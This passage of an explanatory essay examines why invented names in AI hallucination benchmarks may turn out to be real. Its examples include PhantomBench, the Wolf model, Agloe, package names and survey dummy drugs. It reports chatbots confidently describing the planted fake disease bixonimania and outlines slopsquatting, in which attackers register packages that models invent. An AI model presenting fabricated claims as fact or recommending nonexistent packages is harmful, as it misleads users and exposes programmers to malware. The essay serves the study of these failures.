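| Inflection | myelopathy carcinomas | myelopathy carcinoma |
| Hyphen | Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital | Conference on Technology Asia Pacific Digital |
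| Apostrophe | Dock Hill miners' strike | Dock Hill miners’ strike |
| Paraphrase | levamisole dermatitis | dermatitis due to levamisole |

Searching for more forms of a name produces more false alarms. For example, two adjacent keywords in a list can match an invented term, leading the test-maker to discard a good name. This does less harm than keeping a wrong label, because a generator can replace the name immediately, while the label may stay in the test for years.

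Translation is harder to deal with than spelling because nobody can list every form that a name might take in other languages and scripts. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on text in 119 languages. The model could have learned about a local festival under its Polish or Chinese name and so recognise an English translation that does not appear in Dolma. Jung and Gonen similarly warn that when chatbots search the web in languages other than English, the search may find too few matches even for things that exist.

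Searches also miss plenty of text in English. Dock Hill sounds like the name of a small mine, and a strike at such a mine might be recorded only in local newspapers and union minutes. Many libraries have never digitised such records, and some large newspaper archives charge for access.

The corpus may also be out of date before the test begins. Dolma 1.7 ends in 2023 and *PhantomBench* appeared in 2026. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that concepts coined after 2023 "may not be adequately reflected in our estimates". Many of their categories, such as festivals, conferences and elections, gain new members every year. A conference that first met in 2024 existed when they made the test, and the training data for Gemini 2.5, one of the models they tested, was recent enough to include it.

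Registries can avoid some of these problems only if they are close to complete. The species database that Bang and colleagues used for *HalluLens* has more than 145,000 records, but biologists have named about two million species, so it covers about 7% of them at most. A recombined name that belonged to a real species missing from the database would have passed as invented. Lists of medicines have a similar weakness, because manufacturers sell the same drug under different brand names in different countries.

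### Six names from *PhantomBench*

Jung and Gonen print 25 of their names in a table of examples. Six of these names show how much the accuracy of a "non-existent" label can vary when someone searches beyond Dolma.

"Octave of Florian", from the holiday category, is a real feast. In the Christian calendar, an octave is the eighth day of a feast, counting the feast itself as the first. Saint Florian's day is 4 May, so its octave falls on 11 May, the date given in Cantus Database's *List of Feasts*. The database catalogues chants in medieval manuscripts, and its *Octava Floriani* entry gives the exact English name "Octave of Florian". The entry lists one chant, in one manuscript. According to the database's *Kielce, Biblioteka Kapituły Katedralnej, Ms. 1*, a vicar named Chwalisław wrote this book of chants for the church at Kielce, in Poland, in 1372.

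The label was wrong from the start, because the Octave of Florian had already existed for more than six centuries. A model that explained the term correctly would have been marked wrong. It could do so without having the manuscript in its training data, because anyone who knows what an octave is and when Saint Florian's day falls can work out the date.

The holiday category probably contains more errors of this kind. The feast list also has octaves for Augustine, Bartholomew, Blaise and Edith of Wilton, among others. A program that attaches a saint's name to "Octave of" names feasts the way the medieval Church did, so it will keep producing real ones. But one wrong label among 25 printed names does not imply a 4% error rate for the whole set, because Jung and Gonen picked the examples as illustrations and holidays make up only 340 of the 62,411 names.

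"Levamisole dermatitis" is a less clear case. Levamisole is a drug against parasitic worms that doctors have also used to stimulate the immune system. *Drug rash due to levamisole* (Gupta and Gupta, 2005) describes a 33-year-old man who took it along with a steroid for vitiligo, a condition in which skin loses its colour. He developed a fever, and his palms, soles and legs became red and itchy. To find out whether levamisole was responsible, Gupta and Gupta gave him a dose under supervision. Within five hours his fever returned, with itching, redness and swelling of his lips, palms and soles. *Levamisole Causing a Fixed Drug Eruption* (1994), a Canadian case report, states that up to 15% of rheumatoid arthritis patients on the drug have had a rash. Dealers also dilute cocaine with levamisole, and *Levamisole-Induced Vasculitis* describes the inflamed blood vessels in the skin that can result.

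Levamisole does inflame the skin, and doctors have described this for decades as "drug rash", "fixed drug eruption" or "levamisole-induced vasculitis". Searches of the medical literature and the web did not find the phrase "levamisole dermatitis". The label "does not exist" is therefore probably correct for the phrase but misleading about the condition. A dermatologist might object that "dermatitis" usually means eczema and not a drug rash. If a model said that the phrase was unfamiliar and guessed its meaning from the parts, Jung and Gonen would count that as abstention. If it simply answered "skin inflammation caused by levamisole", they would count that reasonable gloss as a hallucination.

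A search for an exact phrase can miss a real thing when the phrase's meaning is plain from its parts, because people may have described the thing for years without using those words in that order. No disease is called "hemophilia lymphoma", but a doctor could take the phrase to mean lymphoma in a person with haemophilia. Some people with haemophilia caught HIV from contaminated blood products, and HIV raises the risk of lymphoma.

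"Ava Tropical depression" is a real name with the words in the wrong order. Hurricane Ava formed in the eastern Pacific in 1973, and Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018. Such storms normally start as tropical depressions, so a model asked where Ava happened could reasonably answer "Madagascar". Whether the label "does not exist" is correct depends on whether the test is about the exact wording or the storm it refers to.

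The other two names are easier to judge. The fair verdict for "Dock Hill miners' strike" is "undetermined", because any records would most likely be in local archives, which neither Dolma nor a web search covers well. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" seems safe to use as an invented name. Carotid stenosis is a narrowing of an artery in the neck and urodynamic tests measure how the bladder works, so it is hard to see what condition the phrase could describe. But a model can use the meanings of the words to reject the phrase for the same reason, without detecting any gap in its knowledge.

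### Searching the model's own training corpus

For a few models, testers can search the text the model was trained on. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of about 1.3 terabytes. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used the Pile to check a set of synthetic names. They were studying whether models give vaguer answers about unfamiliar subjects, as a careful speaker would. They began with real facts, such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, then replaced each subject with invented ones of a similar background, such as other Australian-sounding names in place of Peiper's.

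The facts covered eight relations, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters. Srinivas and colleagues drew 1,000 entities for each relation, half real and half synthetic, and counted how often each name occurred in the Pile. Depending on the relation, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for synthetic ones. Where the median was 2, at least half of the supposedly unseen names occurred at least twice in the training corpus.

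They also searched the Pile's validation set, which is held out from the training text and about a thousandth of its size. The medians there were 0 to 2 for the real names, roughly the earlier medians divided by a thousand, and always 0 for the synthetic ones. For the relations with a median of 0, a tester with only the validation set would have found no trace of at least half of the real entities.

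Srinivas and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to separate real names from synthetic ones. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real name above a random synthetic one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For models with more than two billion parameters, the probe scored over 90%. It did worst on the relations between people and places, where synthetic names also turned up most often in the Pile. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this overlap may have made the names harder for the probe to separate.

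That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing the colliding names and rerunning the probe. If a fraction c of the synthetic names were as familiar to the model as the real ones, even a perfect detector of familiarity could score no more than 1 − c/2, or 90% for c = 1/5. But a name that occurs twice in the corpus can hardly be as familiar as one that occurs a thousand times, so collisions may explain only part of the weakness. People's names also share their parts with thousands of other names, which could make real and invented ones harder to separate even without collisions.

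Gemma produced several synthetic names for each real one, so Srinivas and colleagues could not check them all and relied on samples. They acknowledge in their limitations that "the effect of the contamination may have skewed our results". Even with access to the complete training corpus, they knew roughly how often their labels were wrong but not which ones.

*PhantomBench* offers a similar opportunity with OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma itself. The 3/N bound is unnecessary for this model because there is no need to infer from a sample to a larger collection. Variants remain a problem, because Dolma may well contain "Tropical Depression Ava". Jung and Gonen also tested the instruction-tuned version of every model, which had further training on examples of how to respond to users, and a search of Dolma does not cover those examples.

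### People's names

Invented people are especially likely to collide with real ones because parents and test-makers choose from the same stock of forenames and surnames. Imagine a country of 25 million people in which one person in 200 has a certain forename and one in 2,000 has a certain surname. If the two are independent, the expected number of people with both is

25,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/2,000 ≈ 63

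For the expected number of people with this name to fall to 0.05, so that it probably belongs to nobody, the combination of forename and surname would have to be more than a thousand times rarer. With the same forename, that would take a surname that only about ten people in the country have. A name that rare would no longer sound typical of the country, which is why the original name was chosen.

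There is also no good way to check whether a person with a given name exists. Some governments keep near-complete population registers, but for privacy reasons they seldom let outsiders search them in full. Most people leave little public text, so finding no match for a person's name is weaker evidence of absence than finding no match for a medicine. Matches are ambiguous too, because ten occurrences of a name in the Pile could all refer to one person or each to a different person.

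A more detailed question is safer because fewer real people can fit it. In the shortest version of Srinivas and colleagues' questions, the model completes a phrase such as "Allan Peiper was born in". If the name is replaced with an invented one that a real person happens to have, that person's birthplace is a true answer. A longer version describes the subject as a former cyclist who has ridden in five Tours de France, so an accountant with the same name doesn't make the "does not exist" label wrong.

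Wrongly labelling a name as invented could also harm real people who have that name. If a tester asks about a made-up person's crimes or illnesses, a model may supply details that a reader could take to be about a real namesake. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a ChatGPT reply that falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his sons. That reply did not come from a test of this kind, but a test with invented people could prompt similar output thousands of times.

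Jung and Gonen left people out of *PhantomBench* for privacy reasons. One of their sources, a set of questions about little-known subjects, included many people, whom they identified by the type of question. If a question asked for a place of birth, for example, they assumed its subject was a person and removed the name.

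## How an invented name comes to refer to something real

A label that correctly marks a name as "non-existent" when a test comes out can be wrong a year later because the name now refers to something real. This is a form of label drift, a change after the test's release that makes a correct label wrong or incomplete. Somebody who has never seen the test may happen to pick the same name, or people may come across the invented name and start using it. With software, a model can also keep recommending a made-up name to programmers until somebody registers it.

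### The Wolf language model

*HypoTermQA* opens with an example that pairs a real language model, Platypus, with Wolf, which Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel invented. They wrote in early 2024 that Wolf "did not exist when this paper was authored".

Even then, the name Wolf and others like it were already in use. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) had described Deep Wolf, a program that uses a fine-tuned language model to play a party game about lying. According to Barracuda's *WolfGPT* (2025), a chatbot for cybercriminals, also called WolfGPT, appeared on dark web forums in late July 2023. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user called Bluephazepbk had created a repository named "Wolf" around late 2022, but it contains only a small settings file. None of these was a working language model called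 simply Wolf, so the label was defensible.

The invented name referred to nothing real for about a month. In March 2024, *WoLF* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a "Wide-scope Large Language Model Framework" that answers questions about chest X-rays and writes reports on them. The researchers built it by training an existing language model, Vicuna-7b, on material drawn from patients' records and X-ray reports. A month is hardly long enough to build and test such a system, so they almost certainly chose the name independently.

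Other projects later used the name "Wolf". *Wolf* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes captions for videos. It combines several existing models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, so it is only partly a "Wolf language model". *WOLF* (2025) is a test of how models deceive each other, not a model. Small language models with "wolf" in a longer name include DoppelReflEx's *L3-8B-WolfCore*, from around early 2025, and MetaMateo82's *wolf-memory-mistral-7b*, from August 2026, which the company Featherless hosts.

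A current model that answered the Wolf question by describing the X-ray system would be correct, but its answer would be scored as a hallucination under the original label. The label is still valid for models whose training data ended in 2023.

The coincidence was not very surprising. Developers like to name language models after animals (Llama, Falcon, Orca), so a tester who wants a convincing name and a developer who wants a memorable one are choosing from the same few words. The dataset's terms are less likely than its opening example to become real names. The prompt asked GPT-3.5 for phrases of at least four or five words. It often returned three, but even "Information Cascade Flux" is a much less appealing product name than Wolf. The web search would also have removed Wolf, since the word has plenty of results.

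### Agloe and the wug

In the 1920s, the American map company General Drafting invented a town called Agloe and placed it at a junction of dirt roads in the Catskill Mountains of New York. The name is an anagram of the initials of the company's founder, Otto G. Lindberg, and his assistant, Ernest Alpers. It was a trap for copyists, because a rival could only have found Agloe on General Drafting's map.

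As the story usually goes, Agloe then turned up on a Rand McNally map. When General Drafting complained, Rand McNally replied that county records showed an Agloe General Store there, whose owners had found the name on a map. The store's existence is doubtful, because the account comes from a cartographer who told it in 2002, and longtime residents have said there was never a general store at the site.

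There is better evidence for a fishing lodge. A newspaper reported in May 1930 that Agloe Lodge Farms had filed to incorporate, and the company bought a lodge in the area and renamed it Agloe Lodge. Nobody would arrive at two mapmakers' scrambled initials by chance, so the name must have come from the map. The family that sold the land suspected that the company was a front for Rand McNally, a rival mapmaker. If so, Rand McNally may have created the real Agloe to defend its own map.

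After 1930, "What is Agloe?" had a correct answer, but "Where is the town of Agloe?" was still based on a false assumption. The United States Geological Survey added the name to its database in 2014 as "Agloe (Not Official)".

In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a "wug", a word invented for the experiment. She then showed them two and waited for them to say "wugs". Because the children had never heard the word, they could only form the plural by applying a rule. The experiment became so famous that linguists now call any test of this kind a "wug test". Wugs still don't exist, but the wug test does, and a model that explained where the word comes from would be answering well.

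Berko's other nonsense words included "tor" and "bing". "Tor" was already an English word for a rocky hill, and is now also the name of a network for anonymous browsing. Bing has been Microsoft's search engine since 2009. These look like coincidences, since people could easily come up with such short, pronounceable syllables without Berko's list.

People can only adopt a name they have come across. The oil company Esso distributed maps that showed Agloe, and generations of students have learned about wugs. Most names in AI tests are in data files that few people read, so people probably rarely adopt them, and coincidence is the greater risk.

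### Software packages that models make up

Programmers usually use some ready-made pieces of code, called packages. They type a package's name, and a program fetches it from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name, publish malicious code under it and wait for programmers to follow the model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A model's mistake can therefore give someone a reason to create the package.

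Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 different invented package names in 576,000 pieces of code generated by models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the resulting names against the live registries in November. The registries record dates, so Churilov could tell whether a package had appeared before or after a model suggested it. Of the 2,282 names that had no package when a model produced them, 25 (1.1%) had one about six months later.

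It is harder to say how many of these registrations the models caused. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. A programmer may have chosen a name because it described the package well, and the model may have suggested it for the same reason. To estimate how many registrations were coincidences of this kind, a study would need a control group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested.

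A list of the 104 names that all five models had invented was public by accident for about six months. Churilov found that one of these names gained a package, compared with 24 of the 2,178 other names. There is no sign that publishing the names attracted registrations, but the groups in the main comparison were small. If 1% of names normally gain a package, the study could have detected only a rise to about 10.5% or more.

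Outsiders also could not register many of the names. PyPI prohibits some names, and its security team told Churilov that only 41 of the more than one hundred Python names on an earlier version of the list could be registered. Some npm names belong to a section of the registry that one organisation controls. The rate among names that anybody could register is therefore probably higher than 1.1%.

Another 161 names belonged to packages that already existed when the models suggested them. Earlier versions of the study had counted these names as made up because they relied on package lists from 2025. Some of the packages presumably appeared after the lists were made, but they can't simply be added to the drift rate, because a model may have learned about them in training.

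A name can also stop referring to something real. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. A tester who finds no working package under such a name might label it non-existent, even though the model's training data could include text about the package from when it was available.

Tests that use invented packages face the same risk. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), one non-existent package fooled 16 of 17 models. The paper prints the package's name, so somebody could now register it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) avoids most of the problem by putting a date in its definition of a hallucinated package. A package counts if nobody has registered it, or if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff is unknown, a package also counts if it first appeared less than 90 days before the model's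 release. Registering a package next year therefore doesn't change the result for a model released this year.

### Made-up drugs and laws in surveys

Survey researchers had this problem long before AI. Since the 1970s they have put fictitious drugs on their questionnaires to catch people who exaggerate. In an early study by Petzel and colleagues, 4% of high school students said they had used the fictitious drug "bindro", according to *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*. These students were also much more likely to report using other drugs, according to *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* In a survey of nearly 12,000 people in Norwegian schools, those who said they had used the fictitious "Zetacyclin" were also more likely to report using heroin and LSD.

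In England, the fictitious drug is Semeron. NHS Digital's *Smoking, Drinking and Drug Use among Young People in England* reports that in 2021 only 11 pupils (0.1%) said they had taken it, but 1,074 (12%) said they had heard of it. No such drug existed, but Semeron was once a brand of weedkiller for cabbages and kale. Some of the 1,074 could therefore have been telling the truth, although few teenagers are likely to have known about the weedkiller.

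Another survey drug, derbisol, may also have a real namesake. Gizmodo's *have you ever gotten high on derbisol* says that anyone who has taken it is living in South Korea, lying, or both. This is weak evidence that a product of that name exists there, and it doesn't show whether the product or the survey item came first.

When a survey runs for decades, an invented name has more time to come to refer to something real. ESPAD, a survey of school students across Europe, used a dummy drug called "relevin" in 1995, and the name appears again in *Self-Reported Illicit Drug Use Among Norwegian University and College Students*. In that study, 0.02% of respondents said they had taken it, and the researchers excluded these respondents from the analysis. If a dealer or manufacturer ever used the name for a real drug, the same exclusion would remove people who answered honestly. Replacing the name would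 solve this but make the results harder to compare with earlier years.

Pollsters have also invented laws. In the late 1970s, researchers in Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. No such act existed. A parliament could still pass a Public Affairs Act, but not one from 1975, so the date in the name keeps the label "does not exist" from going out of date.

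### How fast labels go out of date

Nobody seems to have measured how often the invented names in AI test sets come to refer to something real. Measuring this would require searching again at intervals for the names in *HypoTermQA*, *HalluLens* or *PhantomBench*, and separating new things from older ones that the first search missed. Churilov's figure for packages is the closest substitute.

If every name has the same constant chance of gaining a referent, the share still without one after t years is

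S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate per year. Churilov's 25 registrations among 2,282 names in a little over six months give a λ of about 0.021, or 2.1% a year. Sampling error alone allows anything from about 1.4% to 3.1%. At 2.1%, a test with 1,000 names would have about 21 wrong labels after one year and 100 after five.

This rate may not apply to other kinds of name. Registering a package is free and takes minutes, and attackers have a motive to do it, so invented package names probably come into real use faster than invented names for diseases or bacteria. They may do so more slowly than names like Wolf, which many developers would like to use.

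Estimates of how many new words English gains depend heavily on what counts as a new word. Michel, Shen and colleagues estimated from scanned books that English had about 597,000 words in 1950 and 1,022,000 in 2000, a growth of roughly 8,500 a year. The linguists Jack Grieve, Andrea Nini and Diansheng Guo looked only for words that had been very rare and then spread quickly. They found 29 in several billion words of American tweets from October 2013 to November 2014.

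The linguist John Algeo found that more than half of the words a yearbook had listed as new between 1944 and 1976 were missing from dictionaries a generation later. This matters less to a tester than to a dictionary editor, because a product that fails after six months still existed, and its announcements and reviews can stay in training corpora for years. For labels, the rate at which names first come into use therefore matters more than the rate at which they survive. It is also harder to measure, because short-lived names leave few traces.

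None of these figures gives the chance that someone will take a particular name. That depends on how many new names a field produces each year and how many possible names they are spread over:

yearly chance for one name ≈ (new names per year) / (possible names)

Suppose a tester invents five-letter names that alternate consonants and vowels, such as "Belom". With 20 consonants and five vowels, there are 20 × 5 × 20 × 5 × 20 = 200,000 possible names. If companies launch 1,000 products a year with names of this shape, and all the names are equally likely, each name has a 0.5% chance of being taken in a given year. Two-word phrases drawn from 5,000 common words have 25 million possibilities, so the same number of launches would give each phrase a 0.004% chance. Companies and testers both prefer names that sound good, so the risk for an attractive name is higher than this calculation suggests.

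The same reasoning gives a rough order for how quickly different kinds of invented name come to refer to something real. The speeds in this table are judgements, except for the packages estimate.

| Kind of name | Where new referents come from | Likely drift |
|---|---|---|
| One-word names for AI models, apps and products | Constant launches, with a shared taste for short, familiar words | Fastest |
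| Festivals, conferences and elections | New events every year, with predictable names | Fast |
| Software packages | Free registration, open to almost anyone | About 2% a year |
| Medicines | New brands in many countries, though regulators must approve them | Moderate |
| Species | Roughly 18,000 new names a year, spread over a vast number of possible pairs | Slow |
| Long, odd combinations ("urodynamic carotid stenosis") | Almost nobody has a use for them | Very slow |
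| Events with a past date | Only a new name for something that has already happened | Close to zero |

Making an invented name longer does less to prevent accidental reuse when its words fit together naturally. *HypoTermQA* includes "viral content momentum", which a marketing consultant could write in a blog post without thinking of it as a new term. "Like Rush Rave", from the same set, also has three words but is much less likely to turn up by accident.

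An average rate can hide large differences between the names in a test. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 names are short product names with a λ of 0.2, and the other 900 are long phrases with a λ of 0.001. After a year, about 19 labels will be wrong, which is close to the figure for packages, but 18 of them will be product names. After five years, 63 of the 100 product names will refer to something real, compared with four or five of the 900 phrases. Rechecking a random sample of 50 names each year would mostly find phrases that were still unused, while the product names quickly became useless as a test.

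## How evidence builds up around something that does not exist

An invented name can build up a written record even though the thing it names still does not exist. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and planted accounts of it online. Chatbots were describing the condition within weeks, and a peer-reviewed article mentioned it before the end of the year.

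### Bixonimania

Osmanovic Thunström lectures on how language models work, mostly to people in medicine and psychology, and found that few of them knew where the models' information comes from. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that she wanted to follow a condition from a loose mention online to "a full-blown disease" in a chatbot's answers. She picked a name that any doctor should find ridiculous. La Nación (2026) quotes her as explaining that no eye condition would be called a mania, because that is a psychiatric term.

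She started with two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. On 26 April, Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed, posted *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024). It describes a pink discoloration of the eyelids that affects about one person in 90,000, and a program that detects it with 92% accuracy. It then calls this an impressive feat, since "this entire paper is made up". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "the Lying Loser". The acknowledgments thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.

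A second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It reports a trial in which "fifty made-up individuals" spent up to 12 hours a day under blue light for four weeks. Both preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The trial also sorts people into skin types as far as Z, on a scale that has only six types.

A reader who only skimmed the preprints would have seen what looked like an established field. Together they list six references with "bixonimania" in the title, three of them dated 2022 or 2023. Those three cannot exist, because Osmanovic Thunström did not publish the name until 2024. Another is labelled "Fictional Reference" and links to one of her blog posts.

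Chatbots soon repeated the story. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. La Nación reports that Perplexity, a search engine that uses a language model to write its answers, put the condition's prevalence at one in 90,000.

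Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described symptoms and needed more prompting. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies, and would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The press accounts quote individual replies, which show that chatbots could repeat the story, but they don't report how often this happened.

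*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) is a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM), published in the medical journal *Cureus* on 27 November 2024. It describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported the full story on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the trial report by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

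Readers can use these dates to reconstruct what a search for the name would have found and what a model with a search tool should have answered.

| Period | What a search would have found | Best answer to "What is bixonimania?" |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Apparently nothing | "I know of no such thing" |
| March to 25 April 2024 | Blog posts | "A blog describes it, but I can find no medical source" |
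| 26 April to 26 November 2024 | The posts and one preprint, then two | "It appears to be made up, because the paper that describes it admits as much" |
| 27 November 2024 to March 2026 | The same, and a peer-reviewed article | The same, adding that the article relies on one of the preprints |
| Since 7 April 2026 | News coverage, a retraction and a withdrawal notice | "A fictitious disease that a researcher in Sweden invented in 2024 to test AI" |

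To give the answers in the third and fourth rows, a system has to read past the abstracts. The first preprint's abstract contains no jokes and doesn't admit that the disease is invented, so a chatbot that retrieved only the abstract would have had little reason beyond the name to be suspicious. The article in *Cureus* made the record look stronger, although nobody had learned anything new about the disease.

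### Whether the chatbots learned the name or looked it up

Osmanovic Thunström planned for the name to reach AI systems through Common Crawl, which supplies much of the text in training corpora. In the same interview, she also mentions that AI systems take in information from the live web. The published accounts do not establish which route the name took. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the false replies a "direct consequence of their training data", but an AI system wrote that explanation without giving evidence.

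The dates suggest that at least the earliest replies drew on live search. The first blog post appeared on 16 March, so the replies of April 2024 came at most six and a half weeks later. Developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a released model.

The wording of the replies is also some evidence. Nobody could guess "one in 90,000" from the name, so Perplexity almost certainly had access to the first preprint or to something that repeated it. Gemini's reference to blue light is weaker evidence, because some of the questions already mentioned blue light. Copilot's description contains nothing specific, so a model that had never seen the name could have produced it, just as Gemma 3 12B made up a location for the Delta crash.

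Replies from 2025 and early 2026 could have drawn on either training data or a search tool. The preprints were online for nearly two years, long enough for newer training corpora to include them. Asking the same model with its search tool switched off would help show which source it used, since a detail such as the one-in-90,000 figure would then have to come from training.

### How copies come to look like confirmation

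Claims often grow stronger as people copy them. The second preprint says that further research on the mechanism is "warranted", whereas Banchhor and colleagues write that it is "underway". The preprint is about pink eyelids, but Banchhor and colleagues present the condition as a form of dark circles, which were brown, brownish black or bluish grey in their patients. They also found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens. This is not evidence that a separate disease exists, though a reader could take it as support for bixonimania.

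It is not known how they came across the preprint. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, takes the citation as a sign that some researchers let AI choose references that they never read. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper about AI in scientific discovery, states more firmly that human researchers spread the fake disease by relying on AI output. Either may be right, but a simpler possibility is that they found the preprint on Google Scholar and read only the abstract. The fake research also appeared there, according to Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease*, and anyone looking for work on blue light and eyelids could have found it.

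Copying becomes circular when people treat the copy as evidence for the original. One source makes an error and a second repeats it without checking. Someone who doubts the first source checks for another, finds the second and concludes that the claim is well supported. If the first source then cites the second, the error appears to have a respectable reference and its origin is hard to see.

This has happened with an invented name on Wikipedia. In 2008, an American student edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. British newspapers and a book from a university press later used the name, so Wikipedia's editors could cite published sources for the original claim. Unlike bixonimania, the name now referred to something real, because people had started calling coatis Brazilian aardvarks.

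What matters in such cases is the number of independent sources, which dictionaries also consider when they decide whether a word is in use. Suppose that a source is L times as likely to describe a condition if the condition is real as if it is not. With k independent sources,

odds that it is real = (odds before looking) × L^k

Suppose the odds that an unfamiliar condition exists start at 1 to 100, and each independent source multiplies them by L = 10. Five independent sources would raise the odds to 1,000 to 1. At the end of 2024 there were five documents about bixonimania: two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. All five went back to one person, so the number of independent sources, k, was at most 1, and the odds should have risen to no more than 1 to 10. Anyone who read the first preprint to the end would have put them far lower.

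Tracing citations does not always reveal a shared origin. Retraction Watch (2025) reports the retraction of a case report about a young man with "ectopia cordis interna", the formal name of tin man syndrome, which began as an April Fools' joke in 2015. A case report presents a patient, so it looks like a new observation rather than a copy. According to the retraction notice, the authors could not provide the documentation the journal needed.

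### A paper and a technique that never existed

Nearly 400 publications have cited "The art of writing a scientific article", which Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton supposedly published in 2000 in the *Journal of Science Communications*. Neither the article nor the journal exists. The Dutch statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed the odd reference, and in 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies research publishing, traced it to the publisher Elsevier, which had used it as a sample in its instructions to authors. Most of the citations came from conference papers, whose authors had apparently filled in a template and forgotten to delete the example.

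A nonexistent article can build up a record even if nobody who cites it believes in it. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so a search for a phantom title can return a hit and a citation count. This is a problem for tests that use invented publications, because a tester may discard a good title that others have cited by mistake, or a title that no library holds may have appeared in a model's training data. Looking up a publication's identifier is a better way to check whether it exists than counting mentions.

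Language models have made such phantom references much easier to produce. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same team's earlier audit of the open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. The audit flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, which typically had a plausible title and authors but an unrelated paper's identifier. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were made up. The team points out that it is impossible to tell from published papers which models produce such references, or how often.

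In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 made-up references in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. That is about 1% of the papers and a far smaller share of their references, but each made-up reference is now in the published record, where other researchers and web crawlers can pick it up.

A technical phrase can spread in much the same way. "Vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing. Biologists call a bacterium vegetative when it is growing and not dormant, and electron microscopy is a way of taking pictures. The phrase seems to have begun with a digitised bacteriology paper from 1959, in which software had read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. It turned up again decades later in papers by Iranian researchers, probably through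 a separate mistake, because scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique and the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology found the phrase in 22 papers on Google Scholar as of April 2025. When they gave language models passages from the old papers to continue, GPT-3 regularly supplied the nonsense phrase, but the older GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in later models such as GPT-4o. These results are better evidence that models learn such errors in training than anything published about bixonimania, because they show what a model writes unaided.

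A nonsensical phrase can also refer to something real. Retraction Watch (2024) describes "tortured phrases", which result when words are translated into another language and back, perhaps by computer. A well-known example is "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". A program that recombines words could easily generate such a phrase, and a model that recognised it as a garbled version of a familiar term would be right.

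### From unknown name to known invention

An entity is a known invention once there is a reliable account of how somebody made it up, and a well-informed answer identifies it as one. Bixonimania has had this status in principle since 26 April 2024, when the first preprint included an admission that it was fictional, but it became easy to recognise as an invention only in April 2026, when the press reported the experiment.

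The old reply, "I know of no such thing", is still honest from a model that has no search tool and whose training data ends before 2024, but it is a poor answer from a model that could look the name up. Someone who asks about bixonimania today may have heard of it from a chatbot two years ago. They might conclude from the old reply that the disease is rare, whereas an explanation of the experiment would make clear that it was invented.

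Even cautious replies can mislead. La Nación reports that Copilot later said bixonimania, an invented disease, was "not yet" a widely recognised diagnosis, and that Perplexity called it an "emerging term". Both replies imply that medicine may one day recognise the disease.

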